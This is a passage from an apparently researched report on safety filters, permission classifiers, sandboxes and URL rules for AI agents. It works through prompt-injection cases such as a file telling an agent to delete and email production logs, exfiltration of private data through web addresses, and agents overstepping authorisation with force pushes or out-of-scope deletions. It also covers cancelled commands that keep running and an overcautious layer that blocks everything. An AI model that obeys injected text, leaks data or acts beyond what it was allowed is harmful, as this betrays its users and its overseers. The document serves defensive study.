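| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with the adversary | Share of actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
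| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids any action seen fewer than 10 times in a state | No certificate | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses a Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The first filter fails because it assigns zero probability to any harm missing from the logs. Baheri and Wei's filter treats the same gap as a possible danger, and needs to forbid only four of the 96 state-action pairs. A competent agent completed the task in 99% of episodes with each of the five filters.

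The certified risk of zero is probably due more to the outcome lists than to the logs, because leaving harm off a list can bring it down to zero and the logs cannot. With 4,000 samples, a single permitted call with harm on its list would leave a certified risk of about 3% wherever the agent could easily make that call.

### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same filter without rebuilding it. They used three small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, each with and without randomness in its choices. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection telling it to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows five of the seven:

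| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with randomness | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The highest unsafe rate without the filter, 84.7%, came from one of the two controllers not shown. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, although 150 harmless episodes for one controller are still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 2%.

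The 7B model without randomness caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes and in none of the episodes without an attack. The filter prevented this harm by blocking only the 39 deletions, so the model's success rate did not change.

The 3B model did better with the filter than without it. It tended to change permissions before it had confirmation. When the filter blocked that call, the software prompted the model to choose again, and the model often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The 1.5B model always began with the forbidden permission change. The software halted the task after four consecutive refusals, so this model was always safe but never succeeded.

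The theorem also covers much stronger models. But a stronger model may use the tools in ways the engineers did not think of, which makes the assumptions harder to meet.

### Whether the chosen facts capture enough

The most important assumption is that the abstract state and the action contain everything relevant to what happens next. If the engineers forget to record confirmation, an agent that has it and an agent that lacks it are in the same abstract state, even though writing to production is authorised for the first and harmful for the second.

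Baheri and Wei test the assumption by comparing, for each pair of state and action, the outcomes that followed different previous states. If the outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the facts are incomplete. With all four facts, they found no such difference in any of the 15 pairs that had enough data. When they removed the confirmation fact, they found differences in four of seven pairs.

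This test can refute a set of facts but cannot confirm one. It covers only situations in the logs, so it cannot be used to check hazards that the scripted agent avoided. It also goes back only one state, and can miss the influence of earlier events or of anything unrecorded, such as another program using the same file.

Testing a longer history requires far more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action, the number of testable pairs on the grid fell from 160 to zero. When the confirmation fact was missing, the longer history made the measured difference larger, but the number of pairs that failed the test fell from four to two. An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test needs fresh logs for the certificate, because the old logs influenced the choice of facts.

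The guarantee can still hold when some information is missing. If history changes the outcome probabilities by at most η in total, the certified risk rises by at most η × (number of steps) / 2. In a ten-step task, η must be 0.01 or less to keep this increase within 5 percentage points. The largest difference measured with all four facts was 0.08, but chance alone could easily produce 0.20, so logs of this size are much too noisy to show that η is small enough.

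### Missing outcomes and unsafe halts

The outcome lists must also include every outcome that can happen, or the guarantee fails. Listing an outcome that never happens only makes the filter stricter. An engineer might list "file changed" as the only result of a write, unaware that another program publishes everything in that folder. The logs would reveal the mistake only if they already included a leak.

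The assumption about HALT can fail on the file server. If the agent halts while a deletion is scheduled, the deletion goes ahead unless the person who takes over cancels it in time. The earlier calculation counted halting in that state as safe, so its risk figures were too low. The engineers could correct this by counting a scheduled deletion as unsafe, but the filter would then have to forbid dropping the backup.

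Wang and colleagues describe a household robot that has left the kitchen with the stove on. If the robot stopped there, the stove would stay on. In their tests, a strict version of ProbGuard that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with a version that prompted it again.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) explicitly states a similar assumption in a general theory of such filters. In the theory, only actions that the agent carries out can cause harm, so blocking an action is always safe. Because this excludes harm from inaction by definition, the theory gives no evidence that stopping a real agent is harmless.

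A halt may not stop the work. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) interrupted a 30-second command in a program Joshi had built to run agents. The program immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but in all three trials the command ran to completion. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. Baheri and Wei's HALT comes between calls, so it doesn't interrupt one halfway, but a call can return while a program it started is still running.

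### What happens with an open-ended shell

An engineer can list the effects of the six tools in the test, but not those of a shell. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a shell tool's description, which lists its side effects as "anything the command does", including network calls and software installation. The software around the agent does not track which files shell commands change.

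If "run a shell command" were a single action type, its outcome list would have to include every kind of harm. It would also have no fixed probability of harm to estimate from the logs, because the probability depends on which command the model writes. A million harmless commands from a careful agent would not show how likely a hijacked agent is to run a harmful one. The filter would therefore have to forbid shell commands altogether.

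Engineers could instead sort commands into types. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that examines a command's structure, name, options and file paths. It caught 76% of the dangerous commands in the main test and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. The checker is useful as one layer of defence, but if an engineer treated every command that passed as harmless, the certificate would also cover the 24% of dangerous commands that the checker missed, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

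The same difficulty affects the facts in the abstract state. Ray describes an assistant that sends email and payments. Software can check its own records to see whether a payment would exceed a daily limit or whether the user has withdrawn permission. But detecting personal data in an email requires a classifier to interpret the text, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. Ray also shows that an error rate measured on ordinary messages does not apply to messages that an attacker has altered. Abstract states therefore suit spending limits and permissions better than rules about content.

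Confining the shell to a sandboxed copy, as on the file server, would make the list of outcomes short again.

### The argument for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of description can establish that an agent is safe. Their example is a robot in a care home that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. They divide its safety into three checks:

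- **User layer.** Before the robot looks at its surroundings, this layer compares the plan with the request and the rules. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- **Operational layer.** This layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. It would cancel the visit to Room 15 if a clinical procedure were under way there.
- **Functional layer.** This layer monitors the robot as it moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

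Each check needs information that does not exist when the previous one happens. Two runs can have the same request and plan while Room 15 is open in one and closed in the other, so checking the plan alone cannot distinguish them. Two runs can also have the same plan and surroundings, yet the robot bumps into someone in only one of them. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages must leave something unchecked, check it at the wrong time, or combine all three stages in a single component.

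The last possibility weakens the claim because one program can make all three checks in turn, as Bensalem and colleagues accept. They count such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, and argue that separate layers are easier to audit. Their argument therefore supports checking at several times with different information, but does not show that the checks need separate components.

Baheri and Wei's filter partly meets this demand, because it updates the abstract state after every call. The state records whether the agent has confirmation, but not whether the text the agent writes is what the user wanted. The filter also cannot control a command once it is running. Adding facts to the abstract state could help with checking the text, although many of those facts would be judgments about meaning. Controlling a running command requires something that acts during execution, such as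 a sandbox.

Engineers also need a way to combine the guarantees of separate layers. If each of the three layers works with 99% probability, all three work at once with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. But these probabilities depend on the model, so engineers must re-estimate them whenever it changes. Bensalem and colleagues report that existing statistical methods cannot yet do this properly for language model agents, because each step depends on earlier ones and a fault in a shared model can affect several layers at once.

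Baheri and Wei avoid much of this difficulty by estimating only how the environment responds to each action. Their certificate covers fewer kinds of harm, but it stays valid when the model changes. Adding layers would not guarantee useful work either. Bensalem and colleagues concede that an overcautious layer could satisfy its contract by blocking every action.

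## The list of actions Claude Code allows without review

Baheri and Wei could list the effects of six tools, but a commercial coding agent has to use a shell on projects its makers have never seen. In Claude Code's auto mode, a short list of actions runs without review, and a second language model, the classifier, reviews the others. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. In the older manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network requests.

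### Two grounds for calling an action safe

The unchecked actions form a seed set. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching text, navigating code, and anything the user has pre-approved | Run unchecked; the built-in tools cannot change state |
| 2 | Creating and editing files in the project folder | Run unchecked; the user can review them through version control |
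| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, edits elsewhere, starting further agents | The classifier decides |

The built-in tools in the first tier count as safe because they have no effect on the machine. They can still expose the agent to private data or hostile text, which matters more on the web.

Edits in the second tier have effects, and some will be bad. Anthropic allows these edits without review because the developer can see what changed through version control (software such as Git that stores successive versions of a project). This assumes that the project is under version control and that somebody checks the changes.

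An edit can also have effects outside the file if another program acts on its contents. For example, the shell runs the commands in `.bashrc` when the user opens a new terminal. Anthropic therefore excludes protected paths from the edits it allows without review. These paths include shell startup files, Git's own folder and Claude Code's settings.

Anthropic's engineers vouch for both tiers, but the company offers no proof and warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The tiers also leave out some essential work. In the session where the agent fixed three failing tests, they would have covered reading and editing the files but not running the tests. To run them, the agent needs the classifier's approval or a rule from the user.

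### Corrections to the read-only commands

Anthropic lists `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find` and other shell commands as read-only, but whether a command only reads can depend on its options. For example, `find` lists files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them. Claude Code can run `ps aux`, which lists running programs, without a prompt. Forms of `ps` that could reveal those programs' environment variables, where developers often keep passwords, need approval in manual mode. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it does not treat the command as read-only.

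Anthropic is still correcting this list. According to its release notes for October 5, 2026, Claude Code stopped treating `pyright`, a tool that checks Python code for errors, as read-only and began requiring approval for more forms of `ps`. On November 6, it also began requiring approval for some uses of `which`, a command that finds where a program is installed.

Auto mode now relies less on the list. Since September 23, the classifier must also review read-only shell commands before they run, wherever that review happens on Anthropic's servers. The agent's own file-reading tools still skip the review, though the software prompts the user the first time these tools read outside the project. Since October 16, many scripted runs that don't specify a mode start in manual mode instead of auto mode. Nobody is present to answer prompts in these runs, so the software refuses any call that needs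 approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

### Why permission to run Python permits almost anything

Users can enlarge the seed set with a keystroke. When Claude Code prompts for permission to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves an allow-rule, which permits commands of that form in that project from then on. SafeOpt adds a setting only after measurements indicate that it is safe, whereas Claude Code adds the rule on one person's approval.

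A rule for `npm test` covers one job, but a rule that permits `python` followed by anything covers every possible Python program. Franco and Gershenson found this weakness in allowlists containing an interpreter. The allowed set then includes every action the agent can take, limited only by what the user's account can do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a shell allow-rule by June 2026, with 5% allowing every shell command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python or Node. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, about 97% of the people with a rule had in effect allowed everything.

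While auto mode is on, it suspends these broad rules, which would otherwise keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic therefore needs a second list, of rules that amount to permission to run any code, and it admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". A dangerous rule missing from this list lets commands run with no check, which is worse than the unnecessary check caused by a safe action missing from an allowlist.

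Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author did not foresee. It offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but the agent then has to wait for a decision on commands that a rule would have approved immediately.

### Codex limits what a command can reach

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different initial safe set for Codex. By default, the agent may read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking. The operating system confines those commands to a sandbox with no network access, and the agent needs approval to edit files elsewhere or go online. A Python program can therefore run without review, because it cannot send the user's files to a stranger, whatever its code contains.

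The program can still damage the project. Codex keeps Git's folder read-only, which protects the stored versions, and OpenAI recommends read-only access for folders without version control.

This seed is more useful for running tests and less useful for anything that needs the network, such as installing a package. Claude Code has an optional sandbox too, but Anthropic describes sandboxing as "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

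Codex users can also have a reviewing model approve or deny requests to leave the sandbox. Broad rules weaken this review in the same way, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that they "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

### How carefully people approve

Manual mode and saved rules both treat a person's approval as evidence that an action is safe. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts, though they may also have more reasons to disagree with a plan.

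Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

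Experienced users may supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting helps only if the harm happens slowly enough for somebody to notice.

### The planted-command study

Anthropic tested human review with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

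The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had stopped. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

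The comparison has several limits:

- Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the article that announced the product as the new default.
- The testers had no code of their own at risk. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study gives little information about actions that look sensible but go beyond the request.
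- Anthropic's account does not give the share of harmless commands that each side blocked in the study. A filter that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

People did much better in a small study from outside the company. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They saw plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and more than a third of the actions deserved refusal, so they were less likely to fall into a habit of approving. People's reliability as a source of safe actions therefore seems to depend heavily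 on what the prompt shows and how rare dangerous actions are.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because Anthropic did not assign users to modes at random and a language model graded the harm.

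### Misjudged consent

Anthropic's March account gives the classifier's error rates on its employees' work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Both figures come from a two-stage design. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. Used alone, it would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. It allows nearly all the ordinary actions that were wrongly flagged, but also some of the overreaching ones.

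In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for the agent to force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

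This kind of error shows why a fixed list of safe commands can't be complete. Suppose an agent deletes ten old branches, which are separate lines of work in a repository. The deletion is ordinary work if the user asked for exactly that, but harmful if the user said only "clean up old branches" and meant the copies on their own machine. The command and its effects are the same in both cases, and only the authorisation differs. The agent's state therefore has to include what the user has permitted, as it does in Baheri and Wei's filter. With an ordinary request, someone or something first has to interpret the user's words to work out what they permitted.

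According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can clear a blocked action only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force push. The approval normally covers one action. A user can also set a limit such as "don't push", which blocks even actions that the default rules allow. But the classifier rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

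### Stating the authorisation in advance

An outside test in November 2026 measured how much a clearer statement of permission helps. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task came with an answer key that defined what the agent was allowed to change. The agents' automatic checkers wrongly approved many actions outside that scope:

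| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) |

These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. A careful person with the same information could have made the same mistakes. Switching to a stronger checking model did not reliably help.

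Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only Alex's files for one component in the development environment. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they wrongly approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope ones, compared with 67% to 92% without the statement. They also blocked fewer permitted actions, and Claude Code's rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents themselves had the statement from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The statements came from the answer key, so these results show what is possible when a user specifies the scope perfectly.

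The set of actions that Claude Code's classifier allows also changed between repeated tests. In three runs with the original requests, the classifier approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

Users may be reluctant to state their permissions in advance. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants each set four standing rules, for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67% of them. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who were asked to approve each action. Developers seem more willing to commit to a rule, since nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had made one. But most of those rules allowed far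 more than the task required.

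## Deciding which web pages an agent may open by itself

Claude Code's file-reading tools run without review because they don't change anything on the user's machine. Opening a web page is similar to reading a file, but it requires the agent to send a request to someone else's computer.

Browsers fetch web pages with GET requests, which web developers call "safe". MDN's developer reference page *Safe (HTTP Methods)* defines a request as safe if it does not alter the state of the server. Browsers submit many forms with POST requests, which are not safe in this sense. The definition does not cover what the server's owner learns from a request, and MDN notes that servers may log safe requests too.

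### How an address can disclose private information

Suppose an agent reads about knee surgery in its user's email and then opens `clinics.example/search?q=knee+surgery`. The clinic's site receives the words after the question mark and probably stores them in its logs, so the agent has disclosed a fact from the user's email just by opening a page.

An agent can put private data in a web address by mistake, or because an outsider used prompt injection to make it do so. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that the user may never notice, because the agent can request the address in the background while loading an image or previewing a link.

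OpenAI considered allowing only links to well-known sites, but decided this was not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an untrusted one. People also use far more sites than any short list contains, so a strict list would cause frequent warnings. OpenAI expects that frequent warnings would train people to click through without thinking.

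### The public-address rule

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is in an index built by its crawler, a program that visits public pages and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it automatically. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, an address that the user types into the chat also seems to count as safe for that session.

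The seed set depends on where an address came from, not on the site's reputation, because an address that was already public independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. An address that differs from a public one by even a single character is treated as unverified.

This seed set can grow without the agent taking any risks, because the crawler explores for OpenAI's agents and has no user data to leak. Unlike SafeOpt, which cannot cross gaps between safe regions, the crawler can add any public address it finds, however different from the others. It cannot add a document shared among five colleagues or a search for words that only this user would type, so an agent that needs those pages has to ask the user.

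Google uses a similar rule in Chrome, which restricts addresses written by the model to "known, public URLs" (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

### What a public address can still reveal

OpenAI says the rule is meant to guarantee only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. The page may still be untrustworthy or contain harmful instructions, because anyone can publish a page for the crawler to find, and the owner can change it after the crawler has visited.

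The narrow guarantee still has a gap, because the agent's choice of page can reveal information even when every address is public. If a hospital has a page for each of 1,000 conditions, opening one reveals about 10 bits of information. In general, a choice among *N* addresses reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, and the bits from successive visits add up. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so a few visits could in principle reveal one to anyone who sees them all.

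Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this kind of leak, and calls the rule a significant improvement but not a complete solution. It suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in a session. Limiting the number of pages the agent can open would also help.

A weakness in an Anthropic product shows why outsiders must not be able to add addresses during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* in early 2026, Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier results. But those results included links inside pages Claude had already opened, so a page's owner could decide which addresses became available next. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and has since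 stopped the tool from following links found in the pages it fetches. Under OpenAI's rule, an address must already be in the index, so a page can't simply generate new ones for a particular user.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a stricter setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. A site's owner then cannot see which page the agent chose. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date, and the setting turns off agent mode and deep research. A stored page can still contain a prompt injection that affects the answer.

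### Forms, logins, purchases and messages

The public-address rule works because an agent can often use an address that contains nothing about its user. But people fill in a job application or a delivery form to pass on their own information, so a crawler could not have seen the completed form in advance. Even if a public record showed that thousands of people had ordered the same television, it would not show that this user wants one.

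Logging in can make a public address unsafe to open. Suppose a badly designed news site cancels a subscription whenever a signed-in customer opens `news.example/cancel`. The crawler is not signed in, so it finds a harmless page and records the address. An agent using the customer's account then opens the same address and cancels the subscription. According to MDN, sites should not let a GET request change their state, but the web server cannot enforce this. The crawler's record is therefore good evidence that an address is safe only for an agent with no more access than the crawler had.

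Part of the idea carries over to messages. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues suggest that some developers might let an agent send emails without confirmation if the emails use preapproved templates. A fixed template, like a public address, contains none of the user's secrets, so using one protects against disclosure. It can still do other kinds of harm. For example, "The meeting is cancelled" discloses very little but causes trouble if the agent sends it to the wrong people.

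For most consequential actions, browser makers rely on the user. Parker writes that Chrome's agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, payment or message, it tries to pause and either get permission or have the user complete the step. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists contracts, financial transactions and mass emails as points where the agent stops for approval. How well these checks work depends on how carefully people read the prompts, although most people can judge a purchase more easily than a shell command.

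OpenAI tries to make such prompts more informative. When its software detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

For organisations that use Lockdown Mode, OpenAI recommends judging an action by who could see its effect. It treats reading from a trusted app as lower risk than writing to one, and advises administrators to allow writing only if they are confident that only people they trust can see the effect. By this test, a note in a private team folder might be acceptable, but a comment on a public page would not be. Administrators need to know who has access to the folder to apply the test, and it does not cover other harms, such as a wrong entry in the team's accounts.

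### Harmless actions that cause harm together

Doshi and colleagues describe an agent that discloses private information even though nobody attacks it and each tool works as intended. The agent manages a calendar with three tools that list events, change events and send emails. Its user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and agrees to move the meeting. The agent moves it and emails the user's colleagues an explanation that mentions the sensitive appointment.

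No list of individually safe actions can prevent every leak. Suppose an agent emails `summary.txt` to a customer. The email is harmless if the agent wrote the summary from a public price list, but it is a leak if the agent used another customer's contract. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the call has to allow both or block both. A filter that also reads the file may still miss the leak, because a paraphrase of a contract may not look confidential.

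The seed set for such an agent therefore has to be a set of histories. For each sequence of calls and results so far, it specifies which calls may come next. Engineers do not have to store the whole sequence if a few recorded facts are enough, as in Baheri and Wei's abstract state. For example, this simple rule against prompt injection needs only two facts:

| Has the agent read text from outsiders? | Has it read private data? | May it send messages? |
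|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Only with the user's approval |

The rule blocks the combination that an attacker needs, but it also makes what an agent may do depend on the order of its actions. An agent that opens an unfamiliar web page and then checks the user's calendar can no longer send an email by itself, because the page and the calendar both remain in its transcript. It could have sent the same email before opening the page. The rule would not have stopped the calendar leak either, because that leak involved no text from an outsider.

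*ChainCaps*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, deals with leaks of this kind by giving each piece of data permissions that limit where it may go. Anything made from several pieces keeps only the permissions they have in common. If one document may go to Alice and Bob, and another to Bob and Carol, a summary of both may go only to Bob. Passing data through a tool can remove permissions but never add them, so summarising a confidential file does not make it easier to send.

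### Measuring the risk of a combination

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, also presented at ICML in 2026, measures how much risk comes from combining capabilities. Its test, CCL-Bench, turns existing security benchmarks into matched variants to compare different combinations. For example, if attacks succeeded in 30% of runs when an agent had untrusted text, private data and a way to send messages, but in only 1% when any one of the three was missing, testing each capability separately would miss nearly all the danger.

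The paper's filter, CAPSPLIT-IB, stores dangerous combinations as weighted *hyperedges*. A hyperedge is a network link that can join three or more items instead of the usual two, so it can represent a danger that no pair of capabilities creates. When a tool call would be unsafe, the filter looks for the least disruptive intervention that makes it safe. In the calendar example, removing the reason from the email would disrupt the user less than blocking it.

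Across tasks from the benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, the filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.03% to 1.18%. On tasks that depend on context, it also preserved more of the agents' usefulness than defences based on data flows did.

The remaining 1.18% matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.18% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 70%. This figure is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and a particular attacker's success rate may differ from the benchmark average. Doshi and colleagues also warn that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once, and they argue for rules that block certain data flows every time.

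### Deriving the rules from a hazard analysis

To decide which flows to block, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and other complex systems. It looks for accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work correctly. For the calendar agent, the analysis has four steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other people at the meeting.
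2. Identify what each of them could lose. The user could lose privacy, and the others could miss a change of time.
3. Find behaviour that would cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write exact rules for the tools.

This produces two rules. The first makes the details of every event private to its attendees, and restricts anything derived from those details at least as much. An email must leave out whatever its recipient may not see. The second requires the agent to send one email to every attendee immediately after it changes an event.

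The first rule protects all appointments equally, so it does not depend on a classifier recognising which ones are sensitive. The second shows that a safe history can include duties as well as prohibitions. Once the agent has moved a meeting, stopping is no longer harmless, because the other people may turn up at the wrong time. A filter that permits the move must therefore make sure the agent can still send the emails.

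Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some flows, requiring others, allowing safe ones without confirmation and asking the user about unclear cases. It needs labels stating what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring these labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Tool providers would then share responsibility for the seed set, and a wrong label could allow a leak.

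It is also hard to tell which data influenced an email. Once the agent has listed the user's events, they are all in its transcript, and anything it writes afterwards could draw on them. A cautious rule would forbid every email from then on, but the agent could not do its job. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, so that the agent can announce the new time without seeing the medical appointment.

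Doshi and colleagues tested the method on a formal model of the tools, using a program that checks every possible sequence of tool calls up to a fixed length. The program quickly found a sequence that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. The check covers only the modelled tools, and it could miss a harmful sequence longer than the limit. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent. They recommend the method for agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

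*MENTOR* (2026) applies rules that depend on an agent's history while the agent runs. Its software tracks the agent's calls and their results in a game that models how the task can unfold. The current position in the game determines which calls are unsafe and which make progress. At one point in a travel task, for example, booking a train, booking a flight and declaring the task done are all unsafe, while checking the distance makes progress. The software applies these rules mechanically, but it relies on a second language model to interpret the task description and the tools' output. If that model misinterprets a result, the software may apply the rules for the wrong history.

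## Treating actions that can be undone as the safe set

When nobody can list the harmless actions, an agent could start with reversible actions. This makes the initial safe set easier to justify. For example, an engineer does not have to predict whether an edit to a file will be a mistake, as long as the old version was acceptable and someone can restore it.

The rover in SafeMDP followed a version of this rule, using a map that showed where each move led. An agent without such a map has to learn which actions it can undo, or rely on a list of them that someone else has written.

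### A robot that learns to reset itself

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to undo their own work so that a person would not have to put everything back after each attempt. Each robot learned a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return the robot to its starting condition, such as standing upright.

The reset policy also provides a safety filter. Before each forward action, the software estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

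*Q*reset(state, action) > *Q*min

When the filter rejects an action, the reset policy takes over. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q*reset is the estimated probability that the robot will get back to where it started. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would allow an action with a 60% chance of getting back and reject one with a 30% chance. As the reset policy improves, these estimates rise and the robot may go further from where it started.

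In a small grid with squares that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as one trained in the usual way.

The robots still got stuck sometimes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method therefore suits settings where early mistakes are acceptable. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

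Another assumption is that the robot can complete the task in at least one way that it can undo. This holds for a robot that pushes a puck to a target, because it can push the puck back, but not for an agent whose job is to send an invoice, because it cannot take the invoice back once it is sent.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use written declarations instead of learned estimates. Their system, Reversibility Classes, assigns each tool call to one of five classes:

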